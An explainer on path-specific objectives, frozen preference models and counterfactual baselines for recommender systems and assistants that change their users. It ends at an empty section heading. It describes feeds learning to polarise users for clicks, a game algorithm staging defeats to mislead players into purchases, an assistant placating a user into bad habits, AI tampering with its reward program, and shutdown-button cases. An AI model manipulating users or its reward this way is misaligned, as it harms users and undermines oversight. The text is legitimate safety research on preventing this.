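# Path-specific objectives and counterfactual baselines for AI systems that change their users

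## What it means to judge an AI against an uninfluenced user

Path-specific objectives and counterfactual baselines are methods for training and evaluating AI systems that can change the people who use them. Both compare a user with a hypothetical version of the same person who never used the system or used a more neutral one. The methods come from AI safety research, and most of their mathematics comes from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Most of the examples are recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a person sees, but the same questions apply to chatbots and AI assistants.

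Companies train these systems by rewarding some measurable sign of approval, such as a click, a rating or a minute of viewing. How often a person gives those signs depends on their beliefs, preferences and habits, together called the *user state*. The system's output can alter the user state, so a system can score better by changing its user. To measure how much of its success came from doing this, we need a *baseline*, which is the course the user state would have taken under some stated alternative.

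### Two ways to earn a click

A news feed trained to get clicks can do so by learning that a user likes cycling and showing more cycling. It can also show posts that make the user angrier or more partisan, and then show more of what the user now wants to click on. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a feed like this as a running example and suggests that the second strategy might get more clicks because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

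An ordinary learning algorithm can find that strategy on its own. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a feed of political content and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over many steps. The program consistently learned to polarise its simulated users with early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their polarised views then succeeded more often. The simulation was small, and its users had opinions that could shift in this way, so it is evidence that a standard algorithm can learn the strategy, but not evidence of how often this happens on real platforms.

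It is hard to reward an AI system for matching a user's interests without also rewarding it for changing them, partly because a record of clicks does not distinguish the two. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but their different interests will affect what they click next.

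A designer could put the user state into the reward directly, with points for good preferences and deductions for bad ones. This requires specifying which preferences people ought to have, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call an "unenviable task" in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The task is hard, and there may also be no defensible ranking of political views. Where a ranking exists, there may be no good reason to trust a feed's designers with it.

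A reward that never mentions the user's state can still depend on it. Clicks depend on tastes, so a reward for clicks does too. Rewarding satisfaction instead has the same problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The company has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does, so Alice ends up eating badly but truly content, and the reward is high. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) makes the more general point that a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still look successful by the usual measures, as long as the user stayed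 engaged.

### Splitting an effect into its routes

A causal model can, at least on paper, separate effects that the reward function cannot easily separate. A *causal diagram* consists of variables and arrows, with each arrow running from a cause to something it directly affects. For the feed, one arrow runs from the choice of posts to *match*, which is how well the posts fit the interests the user arrived with. Another runs from the choice of posts to *taste*, which is the user's appetite for what the feed offers. Match and taste each have an arrow to clicks. A full model also has a function for each variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and from background factors that the diagram omits, such as the user's mood that day.

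An *intervention* sets one variable from outside. In the standard notation, do(F = a) means fixing the feed F at a, regardless of what normally determines it, and letting everything that depends on F change accordingly. This differs from looking at the people who happened to receive feed a, because they might be heavy users who click a lot on anything. The number of clicks a given user would make under the intervention is a *potential outcome*, written Y(a). Each user has one for every possible feed, including feeds the user will never see.

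Potential outcomes can also be nested. If T(b) is the taste a user would have after feed b, then Y(a, T(b)) is the number of clicks the user would make on feed a with the taste that feed b would have produced. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, explain the idea with a trial that invited some unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent others a booklet of tips. The nested outcome there is a participant's mental health after the workshop if their employment status were what it would have been with the booklet alone. This quantity is hard to recover from data because no participant can be observed under both conditions, a difficulty known as the problem of *identification*.

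In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) uses these pieces to define the effects that the rest of the subject relies on. Let a be a tailored feed and b the default feed.

- The *total effect* is the whole difference the tailored feed makes: the average of Y(a) − Y(b).
- The *natural direct effect* is the difference it makes if taste stays where the default feed would have left it: the average of Y(a, T(b)) − Y(b).
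- The *natural indirect effect* is the difference made by the change in taste alone, with the default feed still on the screen: the average of Y(b, T(a)) − Y(b).

"Direct" here means only "not by way of taste"; the effect still travels through match.

Suppose clicks are the sum of match and taste. By default, match gives 2 clicks and taste gives 1, for 3 in all. With the tailored feed, match gives 4 and taste gives 3, for 7 in all, so the total effect is 4 clicks. If we keep the tailored feed but hold taste at its default value of 1, the user makes 4 + 1 = 5 clicks, 2 more than the default. So 2 of the 4 extra clicks come from serving the user better, and the other 2 come from changing the user.

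The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the example adds match to taste. If clicks were instead match times taste, the default feed would get 2 × 1 = 2 clicks and the tailored feed 4 × 3 = 12, a total effect of 10. Holding taste at its default gives 4 × 1 = 4 clicks, a direct effect of 2. Changing taste alone gives 2 × 3 = 6 clicks, an indirect effect of 4. The remaining 4 clicks belong to neither route, since they appear only when better matching and stronger taste occur together. Pearl proves that the simple sum holds in linear models and gives a more complicated relation for nonlinear ones. Anyone who wants to reward a feed only for better matching therefore has to decide whether to credit it for the joint part, which the natural direct effect leaves out.

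The routes can also have opposite effects. Pearl gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause clots. The pill's total effect on clotting could therefore be small even if its direct effect is large.

Another way to hold taste fixed is to set it at one chosen level for everybody. Pearl calls the result a *controlled* direct effect and shows that it can differ from the natural direct effect. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because without the drug the patient would take no aspirin. If everyone's aspirin is instead fixed at a full dose, the drug has an effect. For a feed, the natural version holds each person's taste at that person's own baseline, while the controlled version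 assigns everybody the same taste. Most proposals for protecting users follow the natural version, which fits the idea that people should be free to differ.

Pearl extends the same idea to any chosen set of arrows, which gives a *path-specific effect*. For the simplest case, *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes the natural direct effect as what remains of the total effect after deactivating the arrow from the cause to the intermediate variable. A path-specific objective rewards a system only for this kind of remaining effect.

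### When a system has a reason to change its user

A feed may change its users without gaining anything by it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define an *instrumental control incentive*, a reason to influence something because doing so raises reward. Let the system choose a decision D, let U be its total reward, and let X be the variable of interest. Write X(d) for the value X would take if the decision were d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy (every best way of choosing decisions),

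E[U(X(d))] ≠ E[U],

where E means the expected value given what the system observes when it decides. In words: leave everything else as the optimal policy has it, give X the value it would have had after decision d, and see whether expected reward changes. In the additive example the better of the two feeds is the tailored one, with 7 clicks. Give the user the default taste and clicks drop to 5. The reward depends on the feed's influence over taste, so the incentive is there.

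The diagram alone shows whether an incentive of this kind is possible. There must be a directed path, a chain of arrows all pointing forward, from the decision through X to the reward. Without one, either the decision does not affect X or X does not affect the reward, so swapping in another decision's X leaves the reward unchanged. Everitt and colleagues show that whenever the path exists, one can choose numbers for the model that create the incentive. The feed has such a path because posts affect taste and taste affects clicks. It also has an incentive to influence clicks themselves, which is harmless and intended.

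*MONA* (2025) applies the test beyond feeds, to agents that act over many steps. It finds that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has control incentives over all later states and rewards, while an agent that optimises each action for just that step's reward and approval has them only over the current step.

Still, the test shows only that an incentive could exist, not how strong it is. A feed that gains a thousandth of a click from radicalising someone fails, as does one that gains hundreds of clicks. The test also assumes that the diagram is correct, and it ignores side effects by design. If a feed ruins its users' sleep but sleep doesn't affect clicks, no path runs from the feed through sleep to the reward, so the test doesn't detect the harm.

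### Four uses of a baseline

A baseline can be used in several ways, and papers that use the word often mean different ones. We can illustrate the differences by adding to the additive example a provocative feed that matches the user no better than the default but raises the user's taste to 6. The penalty in the last column is 3 clicks for each point by which taste differs from its default value.

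| Feed | Match | Taste | Clicks | Clicks with taste held at 1 | Clicks minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tailored | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Provocative | 2 | 6 | 8 | 3 | −7 |

A system that maximises clicks picks the provocative feed. One remedy is to *score outcomes with the baseline user's preferences*, as in the fifth column. The provocative feed then gains nothing over the default, and the tailored feed wins. The general version, which Carroll and colleagues set out in 2024, scores each moment by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the system's influence. The tailored feed still moves the user's taste from 1 to 3, but it earns nothing for doing so.

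A designer can instead *penalise distance from the baseline*. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the general form, for an agent acting in any environment, as task reward minus β times the deviation from a baseline state, where the designer picks the number β. In the example, the provocative feed wins if β is below one third, the tailored feed wins if β is between one third and 2, and the default feed wins if β is above 2. At exactly β = 1 the penalty agrees with the fifth column, but this is a coincidence of the numbers in the example.

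The two approaches create different incentives. Scoring with baseline preferences cuts the path from the feed through taste to the reward, so the feed has no incentive to change the user's taste or to preserve it. A penalty leaves that path in place, and the feed scores higher by keeping taste close to the baseline, even if the user would have moved away for reasons of their own. Farquhar and colleagues stress this difference between having no incentive to influence something and trying to keep it constant.

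A stricter designer can *forbid any departure from the baseline*, an option Carroll and colleagues also include. The system may then maximise satisfaction as users experience it, but only through policies under which preferences evolve exactly as they would have without the system. That rules out the tailored feed and the provocative feed, but also a good teacher. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. It proposes limits on how far a system may shift preferences from a reference course, which is a scheme between a penalty and a ban.

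Lastly, a researcher can use a baseline to *measure influence after the fact*, without training anything on the result. The tailored feed moved taste by 2 points and the provocative one by 5. Experiments that compare people who kept a service with people who gave it up measure influence in this way. The measurement includes side effects, which the graph test leaves out, but it does not show whether the change was welcome or whether the system gained from it.

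### What "without the AI" can mean

Carroll and colleagues observe that anyone who claims a system influenced someone must say "relative to what?" At least four answers are in use, and each has its own problems.

The user's starting state is the easiest baseline to record, but people change even without the AI's influence. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. An agent penalised for irreversible departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would count as an irreversible change. A feed penalised in the same way would have an incentive to stop a teenager's opinions from changing as they grow up.

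A baseline of *no system at all* avoids this problem because it already includes whatever would have happened anyway, but it creates another. In another of Krakovna's toy worlds, an agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back to avoid further penalties for differing from the baseline. Similarly, a language-tutoring system might be rewarded when a pupil passes the exam but penalized for every day the pupil differs from an untaught one, so it would score higher if the pupil then forgot the language. The baseline also depends on what people would do instead of using the system. Someone without a feed may watch television or use a rival's feed.

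A *default action* baseline narrows the comparison to what would have happened if the system had taken some standard action at the current step. Krakovna and colleagues favour a version that compares each step with doing nothing at that step, which removes the incentive to put the vase back. But when the user changes over time, the system's earlier influence on them becomes part of the baseline for later steps. Doing nothing is also not always easy to define, since staying silent when someone asks a chatbot for help is itself an action.

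In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues use *random content* as the baseline. Ideally, they would know how preferences would develop in a person who could take in all the available content and choose freely. Since no such person exists, they substitute a user with a random feed, reasoning that the algorithm at least doesn't select what that user sees. But a random feed may still change people in ways that having no feed would not.

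In the additive example, the choice of baseline hardly matters to the reward for matching, which is 2 clicks at whatever level taste is held. If match and taste multiply instead, the choice matters a good deal. Suppose taste was 0.5 when the user joined, would be 1 on the default feed, and would be 2 with no feed. The same improvement in matching is then worth 1, 2 or 4 clicks, depending on which of these taste levels is used to judge it.

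## Predicting clicks from the user's original opinions

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, proposed rewarding a social media feed for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model would predict the clicks from the opinions the user held before the feed influenced them. Farquhar and colleagues later called this design a *frozen preference model*.

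Let a be a choice of posts, O(a) the user's opinions after seeing them, and O₀ the user's original opinions. The ordinary reward is Y(a, O(a)), and the proposed reward is Y(a, O₀). The change removes the feed's instrumental control incentive over opinions. The feed keeps its incentive over predicted clicks, as Everitt and colleagues note in their 2021 version of the proposal, so it still has a reason to find posts the user will like.

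If the click model is trained on data from people who have been scrolling for an hour, its predictions will include the effect of what they have just read. This would reintroduce the influence that the designers removed from the reward. Carey and colleagues suggest either training the model on data in which each user saw only one post, or using a model that assumes reading one post has no effect on the chance of clicking another.

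### Cats and pandas

A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), an AI Alignment Forum post criticizing the proposal, gives an example in which the proposal works. A feed chooses five posts and offers the user a link to each in turn. The user either clicks the link or leaves the site. The user clicks a link to a cat post 50% of the time. They click the first link to a panda post only 40% of the time, but reading that post makes them so keen on pandas that they click every panda link after it.

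The expected number of clicks is:

- for five cat posts, 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97;
- for five panda posts, 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, because 40% of users click all five links and the rest click none;
- for five panda posts with opinions frozen, 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66.

A feed that maximises real clicks shows pandas, but one that scores posts by the user's original opinions shows cats, because it computes 0.97 for cats and 0.66 for pandas. It loses about half the clicks it could have had. Training on one post per user would produce exactly the figures this feed needs, because nobody in the data would have seen a second panda link.

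The result depends on pandas being less popular at the start. Suppose 55% of users click the first panda link. With opinions frozen, five panda posts now score about 1.16, which is higher than the score for cats. The feed shows pandas, and more than half its users develop a new passion that the feed had no incentive to create. The feed avoids changing opinions only when the posts that would change them are worse according to the user's original opinions. The commenter adds that if every available post changes opinions, the user's opinions will change whatever the feed shows.

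### Ignoring an effect through a chosen channel

The general idea predates its use for feeds. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah for making an AI pursue a goal while ignoring one of the ways its actions affect that goal. For example, an AI could maximise a reward signal while ignoring its effect on the program that computes the signal, so it would have no incentive to rewrite the program.

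Let A be the AI's action, B the channel to ignore and C the outcome, with utility U(C). Let d and d′ be two ways of choosing actions at random. Taylor's score for d′, given d, is

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)],

where the expectation comes from a two-part procedure. First draw an action A from d and let it determine B. Then draw a separate action A′ from d′ and let it determine C, with B held at the value A gave it. A way of choosing d is optimal if no d′ scores higher than d itself does. The result is a nested outcome, in which one action sets the channel and another sets everything else.

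Taylor sets the channel to the value that results from the AI's own behaviour, whereas Carey and colleagues fix opinions at their original value. The difference matters for a feed that has already polarised its users. Taylor's rule would have the feed take their polarised opinions as given, so showing partisan posts could count as optimal if those posts get the most clicks from such users. Showing them would not count as optimal under Carey and colleagues' frozen model unless the users were partisan to begin with.

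A reader of Taylor's post gave a small example of how ignoring a channel can make an AI's predictions wrong. An AI picks 0 or 1, an opponent sees the choice and copies it, and the AI earns a point only if the two digits differ, which means it can never earn one. Taylor's rule ignores the effect of the AI's choice on the opponent, so an AI following it would toss a coin and calculate an expected score of half a point. Similarly, the frozen feed predicts 0.66 clicks from pandas that would actually bring in 2.0. Designers who want such a system have to accept that it will plan for a situation that does not occur.

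*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016) suggests a simpler scheme that cuts the arrow from the action to the channel and lets a separate, default pattern of behaviour determine the channel. This is closer to the frozen model. One objection in the discussion there concerns an AI with a shutdown button. If the default is to act at random, and nobody would shut down an AI that acted at random, the AI will be confident that the button is unpressed and will make no effort to check it. A feed that relies on the user's frozen opinions can be out of date in the same way, and may keep recommending cycling to someone who has given it up.

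### The flaming mace

Armstrong and Gorman argue that the frozen model can fail to remove even profitable manipulation. Their example is a mobile game whose matchmaking algorithm is designed to sell weapons. They cite a patent document for this practice. The algorithm matches a new player with a stronger opponent who has an expensive weapon. The new player loses, decides the weapon was the reason and buys it.

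In the first version of the game, the player can choose between a wooden spoon, a longsword and a much more expensive sword with flames and sound effects. The two swords are equally good, and the player knows this at the start. The algorithm can pick an opponent with a longsword or an equally skilled opponent with the flashy sword. Both matches teach the player that swords are useful, but the second also makes the player overrate the flashy one. To remove the algorithm's incentive to mislead the player, the designers score each match by what the player would buy with their original ranking of the weapons. A player who ranks the swords equally buys the cheaper one, so both matches have the same predicted revenue.

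The second version replaces the flashy sword with a flashy mace, which is again no better than the longsword. A mace handles differently from a sword, though, and a player who loses to a mace starts to learn how to use one. The choice of opponent now changes two things at once, the player's ranking of the weapons and the player's skill. The designers want to freeze the ranking and leave skill alone, so they need to know what a player with some mace skill and the original ranking would buy. The algorithm has never met such a player. Two explanations fit everything it has seen:

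| Opponent's weapon | Player's skill | Player's ranking | In the data? | Purchase if ranking decides | Purchase if skill decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Equal | Yes | Longsword | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace on top | Yes | Mace | Mace |
| Mace | Mace | Equal (frozen) | No | Longsword | Mace |

If the algorithm learns that ranking determines what players buy, the frozen model works as intended. If it learns that skill does, freezing the ranking has no effect because the predictions don't use it. The algorithm still predicts that it will sell a mace, so it keeps sending new players to lose against one. More data of the same kind would not help, since every new player would fall into one of the first two rows.

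In real data, a few players may well learn to use the mace without changing their ranking. Armstrong and Gorman think this creates a different problem. Their version of the algorithm bases its estimate for the third row on the players who ended up there, who may be unusual. They imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then plan its approach to every player around the artist's tastes.

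The artist causes trouble because the algorithm selects people who happen to have the original ranking, when it should predict what an ordinary player would do if their ranking were reset. A later comment under *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* describes an extreme case of the same confusion. An AI enters a lottery and arranges for its shutdown button to be pressed unless it wins. If its designers tell it to evaluate its plans assuming the button is not pressed, it will conclude that it has won.

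Armstrong and Gorman expect this problem to be general. An algorithm with no information about rankings will learn that manipulative matches are associated with certain kinds of skill, which are in turn associated with high spending. Adding the rankings and then freezing them may weaken that association, but there is no general reason for it to disappear. The exception they give is a counterfactual about a random future event, such as supposing that a coin not yet tossed will land heads. No other variable can stand in for the coin because nothing the AI does now is correlated with it, whereas a user's opinions are correlated with many other facts about the user.

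Carey and colleagues anticipated part of this in a 2020 paper, where they warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if other variables can act as "proxies" for the protected one. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, still list a formal understanding of proxies as an open question.

One possible fix is to freeze skill as well. The commenter who proposed the pandas example redraws the game this way and adds a direct route from the choice of opponent to purchases, which Armstrong and Gorman's diagram leaves out. An opponent who wins and takes all the player's possessions will increase sales, because the player has to replace them. A designer could keep finding and freezing such routes, but each one frozen leaves the algorithm less able to raise revenue by any means. The commenter remarks that choosing opponents at random would achieve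 the same result with less work.

### The dispute over side effects

The incentive researchers replied under the post and accepted much of the criticism. They agreed that a system with no control incentive over a variable may still influence it as a side effect of pursuing something else, especially when the variable is statistically related to the reward. They said the concept instead captures whether controlling the variable can be a subgoal. To make this clearer, they changed the term from "control incentive" in the 2020 paper to "instrumental control incentive" in the 2021 paper.

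Armstrong answered that the problem was worse than side effects. When two variables carry information about each other, the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected one.

The mace game supports Armstrong on this. The theorem about directed paths still holds there, since the reward does not depend on the player's changed ranking. But the algorithm has an incentive to teach mace skills, and it can only do so by staging a defeat by a mace, which misleads the player. It picks the same opponent as an algorithm designed to mislead would. An ordinary side effect, like the new panda lovers in the 55% case, occurs because the posts were good by the user's original opinions. In the mace game, the player's original opinions give no reason to prefer the mace, but the algorithm promotes the mace because it incorrectly predicts what an unmisled player would buy.

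The example doesn't show how often this would happen, and it assumes the algorithm has only two kinds of match to learn from. A designer who suspected the problem could give some players a tutorial on maces without a staged defeat and see what they bought. When no such stand-in exists, whether side effects are harmless depends on how easily the user state is harmed by accident. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a separate condition called stability.

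### Recovering the original opinions

The frozen model also requires knowing the user's original opinions. The feed can only infer these from behaviour, and most of the behaviour it has recorded came after it began choosing what the user saw.

The panda example shows how large the error can be. Suppose designers estimate the appeal of pandas from the ordinary logs of a feed that shows five panda posts in a row. Out of 100 users, all see the first link and 40 click it. Those 40 then see four more links each and click them all. The logs contain 260 panda links and 200 clicks, a click rate of 77%, although only 40% of users wanted to read about pandas when they arrived. Cats still have a rate of 50%. A feed that treated these figures as the users' original tastes would choose pandas over cats, and its designers would believe they had removed the influence.

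Both remedies that Carey and colleagues suggest have drawbacks. One assumes that posts are independent, but the panda example violates this assumption, and the commenter doubts that it holds on real sites. The other, showing each user a single post, avoids the error but leaves very little data to train on, so the recommendations may be much worse, whether measured by profit or user satisfaction.

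Designers can also learn little about a person from one click. To get a usable picture of a new user, they would have to pool data from many people, for instance by sorting users into interest groups and assuming that each new user resembles the others in a group. But the feed has been influencing those others for months or years, so it is hard to use their click records to separate their original opinions from the ones they formed later.

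## Path-specific objectives: removing the reward that flows through the user

Holding a user's original opinions fixed when calculating reward is one way to stop rewarding a feed for changing them. Farquhar and colleagues extended this idea to systems that act over many steps and to users who would have changed anyway. Their *path-specific objective* trains a system to maximize only the reward that its actions produce through paths that avoid the user state.

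### Delicate and robust parts of the world

The designer first divides the world into two parts. The *delicate state*, Z, covers whatever is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, and the *robust state*, S, covers everything else. For a video feed, users' political beliefs belong in Z, while the cost of bandwidth belongs in S because the company knows how much it is willing to pay.

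Farquhar and colleagues call a state "subtle" if it is hard to write a reward for, "manipulable" if deliberate influence can easily harm it, and "delicate" if it is both. The definition requires both properties because designers can directly reward a state that isn't subtle and don't need to protect one that isn't manipulable.

A state can be subtle for reasons unrelated to users' minds. A company could easily reward a trading program for moving a share price, but the law may treat that as market manipulation. A designer may also want an AI system to keep to its role, just as societies ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. The program that computes an AI's reward can also be delicate, because an AI that alters the program may also remove the penalty for altering it. The paper can therefore treat several earlier methods against reward tampering as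 special cases of its own.

Whether the method protects anyone also depends on the state's *stability*. A state is stable if influence that is not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. The paper compares such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut when handled carelessly or roughly. Path-specific objectives therefore suit states that are easy to harm deliberately but unlikely to be harmed by accident.

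### The objective and why it removes the incentive

Let a be an action the system is considering and b a default action. Let Z(b) be the course the delicate state would take after b. The objective gives a the score

U(a, Z(b)),

which is the total reward if the system did a while Z followed the course it takes under b. This is the same kind of nested outcome as in Pearl's natural direct effect. The difference is that U now adds up rewards over many steps, and Z(b) is a whole history of the user instead of a single level of taste.

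In the causal diagram for this setting, the current action, S and Z determine the next S and the next Z. The system can therefore affect the user in two ways. A feed can change Z directly by showing someone a provocative post. It can also favour provocative publishers until they dominate the site, which changes S, and the new supply of articles then changes Z. The designer deletes the arrows from actions and from S to later values of Z. The arrows out of Z remain, so the user's tastes still affect clicks and the system can still respond to them.

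Proposition 1 in the paper states that the edited diagram allows no instrumental control incentive over Z. The proof uses the graph test from Everitt and colleagues. After the deletions, no arrow enters Z from the action or anything the action affects, so no directed path runs from the action through Z to the reward. The formula leads to the same conclusion because it uses the same Z(b) for every candidate action, so it gives a post no extra reward for radicalising the user.

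The proposition also shows that the score of action a equals its path-specific effect plus a constant, the expected reward of the default action (3 clicks in the additive example of the cycling feed). The constant is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

A system that acts repeatedly must also assume something about its own later actions. Farquhar and colleagues assume that these actions will follow the policy the system currently expects to use, so the system can treat a long chain of decisions one at a time.

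The proposition applies to the edited diagram used to train the system, but posts still change people in the real world. Designers cannot generally work out U(a, Z(b)) from experiments when a system acts over more than one step, so the paper computes it in a simulation.

### Three ways to fill in the user's course

To compute the score, a designer needs a substitute for Z(b). The paper suggests three.

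| Method | What the designer puts in place of Z | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Default policy | The course Z would take if a trusted policy chose the actions | The designer can simulate users and system together |
| Rule for Z | A course that follows an assumed rule for how Z changes | The designer knows how Z tends to change naturally |
| Fixed value | The value of Z at the time of the decision | The designer can record Z and expects it to change little |

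Suppose a feed is planning in January what to show in October, just before an election. A user's interest in politics is 1 in January and would rise to about 2 by October without the feed's influence. With a fixed value, the feed plans for an interest of 1 and underestimates how much election news the user will want. A rule that adds 0.1 a month gives 1.9, which is close. A default policy could be more accurate if the simulation included the causes of the rise, such as what the user's friends talk about, but building that simulation takes far more knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues consider the default policy the most principled choice, and they consider the fixed value and the rule to be heuristics.

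In all three methods, the substituted value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. Suppose designers survey users every evening and use the answers as the fixed value for scoring that day's posts. The morning's posts will have influenced the answers, so the feed again has an incentive to choose posts that shift them in whatever direction raises its score. At the extreme, substituting the course that Z actually takes under the system's own policy turns the method into ordinary reinforcement learning. The substituted value also must not depend on the policy still in training, because otherwise the standard proofs that learning converges would no longer apply.

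Designers can break the condition without noticing. *Discovering Agents* (2022) finds that fitting the frozen opinion model to past click data, a common practice, breaks the condition because the model's predictions then depend on how people react to recommended posts.

### Ice-cream and a person in the way

A small example in the paper shows how the objective changes behaviour. An agent has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. If it takes the long route, little of the ice-cream is left when it arrives. A person is standing on the short route, next to a river, and the agent can barge them into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

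| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. If the designer uses the fixed-value method, with the person on the path, the agent calculates as if the person is still there after a barge, so the short way stays blocked. The best available reward is then 1, and the agent takes the long way.

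This result depends on a small penalty for delay. The payoffs in the table include no penalty for a wasted turn, so barging first and then taking the long way would also score 1 in the agent's calculation. Any penalty for lateness, such as the ice-cream melting, breaks the tie. But the objective only removes the gain from barging and doesn't penalize it, so an agent with some other trivial reason to barge would do so.

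Farquhar and colleagues also consider an agent that has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barges by accident. When it next makes a decision, the person is already in the river, so the fixed value is now "in the river". The short way is open, and the agent deliberately takes it for a reward of 10. Its average reward is 1.43, compared with 1 for an agent that never acts at random.

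The paper argues that this is often what designers would want. It checks this with a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging, though it assumes that the designer of a real system couldn't write this reward down. An agent that barges by accident and then takes the short way gets 10 − 11 = −1. If it took the long way after the accident, it would get 1 − 11 = −10. Under the corrected reward, the agent that sometimes errs averages 0.9, the agent that never errs gets 1, and the ordinary agent gets −1.

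Exploiting an accidental change seems less acceptable when the delicate state is someone's mind. A feed that made a user more partisan by mistake would serve partisan posts to match the new opinions, and it would have no incentive to undo the damage. Similarly, the ice-cream agent would get no reward for pulling the person out of the river, even if it could, because its reward leaves out every effect that runs through the person's position. Designers who want such damage repaired have to arrange for that separately.

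### Slowing drift in a simulated feed

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a simulated news feed in which recommendations change the audience. There are ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a level of interest in each article type and a level of loyalty, which determines how often users of that type visit. When the feed shows a user type an article, that type's interest in similar articles rises. Loyalty changes depending on how much the users like what they see.

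The recommenders are small neural networks that learn to predict which article a user will click. The simulation trains 20 of them at once, each with its own copy of the user population. Every ten steps, it replaces the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate, a procedure called *population-based training*. This can reward a recommender for having made its users easier to predict over the previous ten steps, even though recommenders do not plan ahead. Krueger and colleagues found that adding the replacement step made accuracy rise faster and also made users' interests and the mix of users change more. When they compared recommenders of equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy.

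Farquhar and colleagues adapted this simulation, with users' interests as the delicate state. They left the recommenders' own learning alone and changed the score that decides which ones survive. Instead of using clicks from the users as they had become, the new score used the clicks that users with baseline interests would have made. They tried all three baselines:

- For the default policy, they simulated how interests would have developed under a feed that picked articles at random.
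- For the rule, they assumed that each user type's favourite kind of article became slightly more popular with it at every step.
- For the fixed value, they used the interests that users had at the start.

They ran the simulation with 100 random seeds, for 2,000 steps each. All three versions slowed the drift in interests compared with ordinary training, and the default policy did slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer.

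The drift did not stop, however. Even a feed that chose articles at random caused some drift, because people in this simulation always become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate feed keeps showing people the same few topics, so it causes more drift than a random one even when it has no incentive to cause any.

The experiment shows that the objective can remove a particular pressure without making recommendations worse. It is weaker evidence of how the objective would work on a real site. The experimenters wrote the rules by which users change, so they could look up every user's interests and compute exactly what a user with different interests would have clicked, whereas a company has only click data. Krueger and colleagues call the environment "an extremely crude representation of reality".

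Dividing the state into delicate and robust parts also involved a moral choice. Farquhar and colleagues treated loyalty as robust because they see nothing wrong with a feed that keeps users by serving them well. As they intended, none of their versions noticeably changed how loyalty developed. But a feed can also become more accurate by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict, which Krueger and colleagues count among the ways that algorithms create filter bubbles. In their original runs, the audience typically shrank to one type of user within a few hundred steps. To prevent this, a designer would have to treat the make-up of the audience as delicate too.

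### Why swapping users between recommenders failed

Krueger and colleagues proposed their own remedy, *context swapping*, in which the recommenders rotate through the copies of the environment, one per step. A recommender that makes its current users more predictable then passes the benefit to whichever recommender comes next, so it gains no advantage when the replacement step compares them.

They tested the idea on a simple game in which an agent repeatedly plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point on the next step. The designers want a short-sighted agent, so it should defect. Ordinary short-sighted learners nearly always defected, but adding population-based training often led them to cooperate. Context swapping reduced cooperation to almost zero in most versions of the game, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten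 learners and a replacement step after every move.

In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift caused by population-based training. Unlike the copies of the game, the copies of the news audience diverge, because each audience changes according to what it has seen. After a while, the best recommendations for one are wrong for another. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method doesn't suit this environment.

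Farquhar and colleagues describe context swapping as a restricted form of the default-policy baseline, with other recommenders' audiences standing in for the counterfactual users. The substitution is imperfect because each recommender eventually returns to an audience it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive but does not remove it. The audiences also drift apart from their common starting point, whereas a proper baseline would begin from the current user at each decision.

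In their runs, context swapping seemed to work at first, because the constant changes of audience slowed learning and a poor recommender causes little drift. Later, the variety of audiences made the recommenders more accurate, as varied training data often does, and this greater accuracy caused more drift.

### When side effects do the harm

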